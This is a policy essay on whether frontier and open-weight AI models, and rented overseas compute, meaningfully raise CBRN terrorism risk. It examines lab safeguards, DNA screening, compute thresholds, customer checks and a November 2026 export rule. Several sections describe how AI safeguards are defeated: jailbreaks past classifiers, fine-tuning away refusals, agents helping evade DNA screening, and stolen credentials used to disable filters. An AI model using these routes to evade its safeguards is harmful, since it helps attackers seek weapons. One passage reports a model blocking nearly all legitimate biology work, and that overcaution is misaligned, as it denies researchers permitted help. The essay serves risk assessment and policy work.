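Anthropic put stricter protections around Opus 4 in May 2025 because, it later explained, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training who tried to develop CBRN weapons. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at some of the test tasks. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that someone might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

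In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Both decisions were precautions. Each company established only that it couldn't rule out AI helping amateurs make weapons, although people sometimes cite the decisions as findings that it can.

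The current classifications are only slightly more certain. Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has this capability, but in the detailed discussion it writes that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that, to be conservative, it treats the model as having the capability. The second threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the handful of world-class experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has not placed any Claude model above CB-2, but in June 2026 it called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

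The newest Claude model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 and was also classified below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from tests in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the classification but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't tell how close the models are to CB-2 without a numerical threshold.

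OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of evaluations for Critical, the level above High.

CB-1 is the relevant threshold for most terrorists. CB-2 describes a team with money and trained scientists, which better fits a state programme or possibly a group like Aum Shinrikyo. When Anthropic explained the strict biology safeguards on Fable 5, it cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That assessment is a good reason to restrict a powerful model, but it is little evidence of what a small clandestine group could do.

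### Models that design biology

Besides chatbots, relevant kinds of AI include biological design models, which learn from large collections of protein or DNA sequences and propose new ones. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used such models to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The researchers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the models' training data.

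A warning about chemical weapons came in 2022, when Urbina and colleagues at a drug discovery company described changing a model that normally penalized toxicity so that it rewarded it. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work.

General models are now starting to do this specialised work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including those for protein design. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The tools rebuilt by a version without safeguards achieved between 78% and 107% of the originals' performance. An attacker who could get that version would therefore need less expertise to obtain a design tool.

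This probably doesn't help a terrorist much at present. A design on a computer is only the start of drug development, and most candidates never do anything useful in a living body. A harmful design would face similar odds, and its maker would have to test it somehow. Terrorists also have little need for new agents while the known ones are so hard for them to make. Some evidence also suggests that older models did not lead even experts to new dangers. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked trained biologists to predict the effects of a biological threat that was about to become public. Ten who used a Claude model showed no significant advantage over those who used web search. The study was very small, and the model is now about two years old.

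Design models could matter sooner in another way, by making dangerous DNA harder for suppliers to recognise. The laboratory trial is reassuring only if biology remains manual work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, with harmless organisms as stand-ins. If automated laboratories become cheap and accept orders from anyone, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter much less.

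### What extremists have done with AI

Extremists have used AI to prepare attacks, but with conventional explosives rather than CBRN weapons. On 1 January 2025 a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. Organised groups seem to use generative AI mostly for propaganda and translation, as monitors such as Tech Against Terrorism have documented.

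There seems to be no public case in which AI helped a terrorist make a CBRN weapon. The two bombings and the attempt at Windsor Castle did not involve one. In all three cases the attacker used a consumer chatbot, and nothing suggests that anyone rented AI chips or depended on a data centre abroad.

The absence of known CBRN cases involving AI is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. CBRN terrorism was very rare before chatbots existed, so a few years without an attack would be likely even if the risk had doubled. Police and AI companies also don't disclose every plot they stop or conversation they block. But the known cases do show that people planning violence tend to ask chatbots for help with familiar weapons they already had in mind.

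Together with the trials, this makes the first premise fairly plausible for biological weapons, less certain for chemical ones because far fewer people have studied them, and weak for nuclear and radiological ones. AI probably makes some steps easier for a novice, but the whole task remains very hard. If AI raised the success rate on the core laboratory tasks 1.3-fold, which is close to Hong and colleagues' central estimate, the internet group's rate would rise from 6.6% to about 9%. That increase would matter if many people were trying, or if a single success could start an epidemic. A group that already has trained scientists may gain more, because its members can recognise bad answers and ask better questions.

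### Screening DNA orders

Several safeguards work the same way wherever the AI chips are. A group that wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would need synthetic DNA, which most buyers order from a specialised company. Careful companies check each order against databases of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, promise to do both and say they represent about 80% of the market.

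The remaining 20% is an obvious gap, because most countries have left screening voluntary. The 2024 US policy applied only to researchers with federal funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Companies that screen can also make mistakes. In a test that MIT researchers ran with the FBI's knowledge, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which were harmless as delivered.

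AI can make this control less reliable. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that protein design models could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. They worked only on computers and warned the software's developers before publishing. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to keep their function.

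General AI models can also try to get past commercial screening. In SecureBio's test of this ability in AI agents, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra. In a similar test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in practice. The two results are hard to compare, but neither is a reason to rely on screening alone. Screening also offers no protection against a natural pathogen, a toxin taken from a plant or any chemical weapon.

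### Controlling chemicals and radioactive sources

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to keep weapons materials away from terrorists, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare and control listed chemicals. These rules work best for substances with few uses besides weapons, and less well for common industrial chemicals, which companies trade in quantities too large for anyone to inspect every shipment.

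Rich countries also have gaps in chemical security. The United States used to require high-risk chemical sites to meet security standards and check workers against a terrorist watch list. Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later.

Governments guard nuclear weapons material heavily, which is probably the best single reason to consider AI-assisted nuclear terrorism unlikely. Radioactive sources are more exposed because thousands of hospitals, building sites and factories use them. Since 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, has recorded more than 4,000 incidents in which nuclear or radioactive material went missing or turned up where it shouldn't have. Most were not malicious, but about 350 involved confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. The agency's code of conduct for radioactive sources is not legally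 binding.

AI models don't change these rules, and a customs officer or chemical supplier can refuse a suspicious buyer without knowing whether a chatbot wrote the order. Material controls therefore hold up unusually well as AI improves. They protect least against biological weapons, where know-how matters most, because someone who works with living organisms needs only a small amount to begin with, which leaves much less for an inspector to find.

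### Refusals and monitoring by model providers

The companies that run AI models defend against misuse mainly by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs, called classifiers, that read conversations and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic also restricts who can get exemptions, pays people who find weaknesses in its defences, and tracks malicious users. It believes that these measures, together with security against theft of the model, make catastrophic chemical and biological risk low but "still not negligible".

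SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a company might want both classifiers and a model that itself refuses dangerous requests. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting past DNA screening, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. Ordinary users were never exposed to the fault because the versions with full safeguards had always blocked these requests, but only the classifiers had been blocking them. An attacker might get past classifiers with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards, and companies sometimes switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

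Jailbreaking AI models is getting harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers adjust their approach after each reply, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. GPT-6 Astra did better on this measure than OpenAI's earlier models. But human testers have had an easier time with some other models. In the 2026 study of novices, most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

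Strict filters also block legitimate research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a dangerous request can look just like ordinary research. This made the model nearly useless to biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August 2026, but still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Researchers at vetted organisations can apply for Mythos instead, in which case preventing misuse depends partly on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

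None of this depends much on the host country as long as the developer controls the system, because every request should go through the same filters. But anyone else who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. A thief could do this with a stolen model, and anyone with enough chips to run an open-weight model can do it with that.

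## How much compute misuse would need

The second premise of the claim is that dangerous uses need compute or models that malicious actors cannot otherwise get. This is plausible for training a model but doubtful for running one. Training a rival to the best closed models takes tens of thousands of chips for months, while running an open-weight model without its filters takes about one good server. Whether the premise holds therefore depends largely on what an attacker would want to do.

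### Four uses compared

Researchers measure training in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. They estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter (a number in the model's weights) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because the chips no longer have to work out how to adjust the weights.

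The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives figures for estimating the training compute of one example, Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection released in November 2026. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection first trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. If those chips ran at 40% of their peak speed throughout, this stage added about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since generating text tends to use chips less efficiently.

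Frontier training runs use even more compute. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at several times 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers have added many chips since. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the additions will bring SpaceXAI's total to nearly 1.44 million GPUs.

Biological design models are much smaller. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which implies roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Evo 2 is unusually large for its kind. Many useful protein design tools needed a tiny fraction of that compute, and a university laboratory can train them on a handful of chips.

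Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute compared with these numbers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove them in minutes. For a model like Beam, this probably takes between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. A 2,000-token answer from the same model takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly a trillionth of a frontier training run.

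Memory is a tighter limit than speed on running a model, because the chips have to hold all the weights at once. At one byte per parameter, Beam needs about 500 gigabytes, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640. Some open models are bigger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as by far the largest, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 18 H100s, so it needs three such servers, or one server of Nvidia's newest chips.

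### A worked example

US export rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so one H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Exporters add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment to get its total, according to the licence instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile.

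BIS drew a line at 12 million TPP in its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster points out that the total counts across data centres that operate as one. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. The cluster then delivers

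760 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second,

or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a month.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if trained mainly on biological sequences. The 760 H100s would pass the biological threshold in about four days but would need over ten years to reach 10²⁶. A cluster of 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the number the US government approved for each of G42 and Humain, would reach 10²⁶ in about five weeks.

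| Use | Rough compute (FLOP) | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10²⁶ or more | Over ten years |
| Training a large biological design model | 10²⁴ | One to three months |
| Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | Seconds of arithmetic, minutes in practice |
| Getting one long answer from a model | 10¹⁴ | Far less than a second of arithmetic |

A threshold of 12 million TPP can therefore stop a customer from training a frontier model unnoticed, and might detect a developer rushing to train a large biological design model. It can't detect anyone who is removing the safeguards from an existing model or asking it questions, which are the uses that would appeal most to a small group without experts.

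Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. The eight H100s that can run Beam have a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the present threshold. The world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would make about two million servers of that size, and nearly all of their users are companies, universities and hobbyists. An export agency probably couldn't license them all.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. It did not mention terrorism, so this number was not designed to catch terrorists. BIS's view of what counts as a small quantity has also changed with its policy on China. Its *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, part of the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, let a single recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

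### Thresholds on training

Governments have also set compute thresholds for models instead of clusters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. The United States no longer has its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and Britain has only non-statutory guidance. None of the three attaches any duty to running a model.

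That omission matters more as developers get better results from extra computing at the time of use. A model can try a problem many times, or reason for longer, to make up for less training. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This score would better reflect what a model can do, but a regulator would still have to know how much inference each user uses, and nobody reports what they run on their own server.

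Beam is also an example of how a strong model can fall below a training threshold. Its training compute is well below 10²⁶ FLOP and could be above or below 10²⁵, yet it ties for third among 13 open models on virology questions. Ansari seems right that thresholds work as a first screen. A government can use them to identify the few companies to question before a release, and these companies are easy to find because they own so many chips. The 10²³ threshold for biological models was more plausibly about weapons. Evo 2 exceeded it about twentyfold, but was released a month after Trump revoked the order.

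### The open-weight objection

The most serious objection to the second premise is that a terrorist can download a capable AI model for free and run it on a few chips anywhere. Better guards or customer checks at a large cluster abroad would not prevent this.

How strong this is depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, found somewhat longer gaps. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

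The choice of benchmark explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably closer to what a user would notice.

Testers have measured hacking skills more carefully than most other skills. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI, the British institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed as well as closed models released four months earlier. Its tests in 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the institute's estimate of the lag as four to seven months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months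 for GLM-5.3 in October, and UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. So the gap is not clearly shrinking, though it has stayed under a year.

Open models do well on written biology tests. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In Reflection's comparison, GLM-5.2 had the highest score on the text-only virology questions, 56.4%. That is close to the scores of the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models, although the question sets may differ. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% on a set of research problems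 where biologists with PhDs average below 14%.

The gap looks wider when a model has to carry out a task by itself. Kimi K3 scored highest of the open models in a simulation of getting dangerous DNA sequences past screening software, with 46.2%, compared with 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in SecureBio's test. The two sets of graders may not have been equally strict.

Misusers would hardly need to remove the safeguards from many open models. Reflection gave 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests from the BioTIER benchmark, all of which a model should refuse. Ten of the models refused at most 35.9% of the requests, and Beam refused 64.6%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right.

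The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or motive to train away a model's refusals. The main worry is therefore determined attackers. Skill may be less of an obstacle than it seems, though, because one competent person can alter a model and share the result. Closed models can be altered too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites experiments by Qi and colleagues, who undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. But a company can withdraw such a service or block a customer, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

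It is less clear how dangerous the open models are in absolute terms. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025, and GLM-5.2 is about as capable as an OpenAI model from five months later. So open models have probably passed the point at which OpenAI began to require stronger safeguards. But companies draw these lines differently. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as High, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN weapons. In Reflection's own trial, 17 of the 20 participants, using either Beam or Kimi K3, scored zero on a written plan, which suggests that novices are still far from being able to make a weapon.

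Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, reasoning that the model adds nothing material to what comparable open models already offer. (Reflection's framework has no category for radiological or nuclear weapons.) This comparison is a fair way to judge one release, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one, the total risk can grow considerably without any company having to hold a model back. A fixed limit would prevent that, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

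The computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The original GPT-4 of 2023, a much weaker model, had 1.8 trillion parameters by scaling01's figure and needed a rack of hardware. Reflection reports that Beam needs three to four times less compute to run than many models of its class, and Ansari describes how abilities that once required a cloud service are moving onto consumer machines.

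*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace holds, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will be matched by one that takes 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and 760 H100s could complete that training run in about a year. A threshold fixed in FLOP or TPP therefore lets through stronger models each year unless somebody lowers it.

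### What a large cluster could still add

Supporters of the second premise can answer that open-weight models do not yet have the newest capabilities. Someone who wants the abilities of Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra without the filters has to defeat the provider's safeguards, steal the weights or wait for open-weight models to catch up. By the estimates above, the wait is between four and ten months. That gives defenders some of the time BIS hoped to gain with the Diffusion Rule, but it would probably not discourage a patient group such as Aum Shinrikyo, which worked on biological weapons for about five years.

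Stealing a frontier model's weights would avoid the wait, and the thief still wouldn't need a large cluster. If the model is no more than a few times the size of Kimi K3, about a dozen servers could run it. A large site matters here only because the weights could be stolen from it.

Large clusters can produce new open models, and a host country with weak rules might let a developer skip the testing and filtering. A cluster of 760 H100s would need about four months to repeat Beam's first stage of training and nearly three years to repeat the reinforcement learning. A cluster of 35,000 Blackwells could do both in around ten days of computing, not counting the months of experiments a developer needs beforehand. A single release of an untested, unfiltered model could help attackers everywhere, even if they had no access to the cluster.

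This argument is weakest on the host country. The best open models come mostly from Chinese companies, and Beam comes from an American one. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the US export control on closed models' weights, but that control would not have applied to an open release anyway. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published its Falcon models since 2023 with no known link to weapons. A careless developer could do the same damage from a data centre in Texas, because this risk depends on the developer's care and the law on releases.

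Biological design models make the argument somewhat stronger because they need much less compute. A team that did not filter dangerous viruses out of its training data could train a model the size of Evo 2 on 760 H100s in about three months. The team would need machine learning engineers, biologists and suitable data, so a government programme or a well-funded laboratory is much more likely to do this than a terrorist cell.

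A big cluster can also run many AI agents at once. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that heavy use may force people onto cloud services, where a provider could check who they are. If we roughly assume that chips run at 5% of peak and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, 760 H100s could run over 10,000 agents based on Beam. But a single eight-chip server could run more than a hundred, which is a large staff for a clandestine group.

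More attempts improve results. On the DNA screening task, Beam averaged 27.9%, but its best of three attempts on each target averaged 51.6%. To benefit, a user has to know which attempt is best. The graders knew this, but a novice usually would not, and 10,000 agents would mostly give a novice more plausible answers to choose from. Checking those answers would take experts or laboratory work, which the cluster can't provide. A state programme with scientists and automated laboratories could make much better use of the extra agents.

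For a small group that wants help with a known chemical or biological weapon, the second premise is mostly false. The models it could use are free, run on one to three servers, and trail the best closed models by less than a year. The premise is closer to true where a large site stores an unreleased model that someone could steal, where a developer trains a new model there and publishes it carelessly, or where the user is a government with its own scientists. A terrorist who did rent compute abroad would probably order only a handful of chips, too few to reach any current threshold.

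## Renting compute without being identified

A terrorist who wanted to run an open-weight model without its filters might rent a server instead of buying one. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on what the provider asks the customer, and several companies may stand between the chips and the person using them.

### From the chips to the user

A data centre owner supplies the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider installs chips there and rents them out by the hour or the year. A reseller may buy some of that capacity in bulk and sell it in smaller pieces under its own name. The customer logs in remotely, loads a model and data, and reads the results. Large companies such as Amazon often run the data centre and rent out the chips themselves. Some small resellers own little more than a website and a few contracts.

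Companies that supply computing power usually know only their direct customers. The data center's owner knows which cloud provider rents the space, and the cloud provider knows which reseller pays the bill. Only the reseller deals with the final customer, and it may have only an email address and a working payment card. Even a careful reseller may not know who is using the account, because the customer can share the login or have it stolen.

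The Wall Street Journal traced one such chain in November 2025. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks holding about 2,300 of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat put the racks in a data centre in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai that would have needed an American licence to buy the chips. Nobody seems to have hidden who the customer was, because American law allowed the rental. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

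Smaller purchases are harder to trace. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid an intermediary about $28,000 for an Amazon cloud account with access to restricted Nvidia chips. Reporters found the purchase only because the university had published its tender documents. Amazon had dealt with the intermediary, and said it complied with American law.

### What a terrorist front could do

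Companies and universities from embargoed countries have rented chips that they could not freely buy. There seems to be no public case of a terrorist group doing the same, so it is an inference that a terrorist front company could. The Chinese cases support that inference only weakly. INF Tech, for example, had a lawful contract and plenty of money, and it did not have to get past a provider that was trying to keep it out.

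Ordinary cybercrime provides better evidence. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on its cloud, disabling some of the safeguards and reselling the access to people who made abusive images. It later named four members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group was small and had no data centre or state backing. Checks on new customers would not have stopped it, because the accounts belonged to real companies that had presumably passed them. Microsoft still noticed the misuse because it ran the models itself and could see their output.

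Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals and equipment through front companies that its members had set up. A similar group today could probably rent a server in the same way, and more easily, because a small firm that wants eight AI chips looks like thousands of others. It is less clear that a group would bother, since it could buy a server and have no provider to deal with.

### What customer checks involve

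Supporters of customer checks take the idea from banking, where the law requires banks to find out who their clients are. A full check has four parts. First, the provider establishes the customer's identity by comparing their name and address with an independent source. If the customer is a company, the provider also looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, because the provider may learn nothing from the company's name alone. The provider then watches for risk triggers, such as a new company with no visible business or a customer who won't explain a very large order. Finally, it keeps records and reports certain customers or transactions to the government.

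When a company rents compute, finding its owners is the hardest part of identifying the customer. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how well firms that set up companies do this, in an experiment published in 2012. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing who owned it, and emailed more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms replied less often when the email hinted at terrorism, but some still offered to help.

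In an experiment, firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the United States and Britain. The experiment is old and did not involve cloud providers, but it bears on the third premise because rich countries with strong courts did not necessarily have careful firms. In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted American companies from a new duty to report their beneficial owners to the government.

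India has gone much further than the United States in regulating cloud providers. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's location) to record customers' verified names and addresses, ownership and reasons for hiring the service. They must keep these records for five years. The order may not be well enforced, but on paper it is harder to rent computing power anonymously from an Indian provider than from an American one.

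### From a research proposal to a bill

In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run checks on their customers. They wanted to give officials early warning of dangerous advances in AI and to close the gap that let companies rent chips they could not import. They also pointed out that a provider can suspend a rental at any time, whereas a government cannot easily take back an exported chip.

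Egan and Heim proposed a compute threshold that would change over time, so that checks would cover developers of frontier models but not most other customers. That was sensible for their purpose, but the checks would miss nearly anyone who wanted to run an existing model on a single server. Their proposal remains a research idea, though they anticipated later policy.

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 would have covered much smaller customers. It grew out of an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after foreign hackers had used rented American servers. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control of the customer or at least a 25% stake. They would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and to report foreign customers who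 trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

This proposal addresses the worry about terrorists better than anything the US government has adopted since, because it required identity checks for any amount of compute and applied them to resellers' customers too. But it did not cover foreign-owned providers that weren't reselling American services, and a foreign customer could have avoided the check by posing as American. The Commerce Department never finished the rule, which lost part of its legal basis when Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025. The rule also relied on a 2021 order on customer identity that Trump himself had issued.

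Congress took a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could require licences for the remote use of controlled items as well as their shipment. The House passed a version in September 2024 that lapsed when that Congress ended, and passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill does not seem to have become law. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on the 2018 act when it took action in November 2026.

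Even if the bill passes, BIS would still have to write rules about which users need a licence, and providers would then have to find out which of their customers those rules cover.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS published its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November without waiting for the bill, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so the government can enforce it while taking public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

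The main change is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. In it, BIS attached a licence requirement to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, which includes China. BIS decides applications case by case.

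The restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on where the data centre is. BIS wrote that it applies "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centres in arms-embargoed countries. It therefore covers a data centre in Norway that rents enough chips to a Beijing company or to that company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS already treated chip sales this way, and in May 2026 it confirmed that subsidiaries abroad need a licence too, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

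A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 760 H100s. The chips in the Jakarta case come to more than 80 million TPP by Nvidia's published speeds, so a similar deal today would need a licence. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers would exceed the limit with a combined 12.6 million TPP, although each provides only about 6.3 million.

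If a data centre starts to provide that much compute to such customers after its chips are delivered, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if someone else bought the chips. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

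BIS also requires "robust due diligence" from exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories, which must check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. The legal test is "knowledge", which under the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so a provider can't safely protect itself by not asking questions.

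BIS separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the government receives monthly reports, according to Stan. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and bans on particular companies. These threats give the five governments a good reason to watch their providers more closely, though mainly for Chinese customers.

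### Where a small customer falls outside the rule

In giving its reasons for the rule, BIS warned that access to this much compute could help train and run models for "more effective weapons of mass destruction", as well as for cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the passage is about military and intelligence activities, and the rule is designed to catch companies that would support them. A small clandestine group escapes the rule in several ways.

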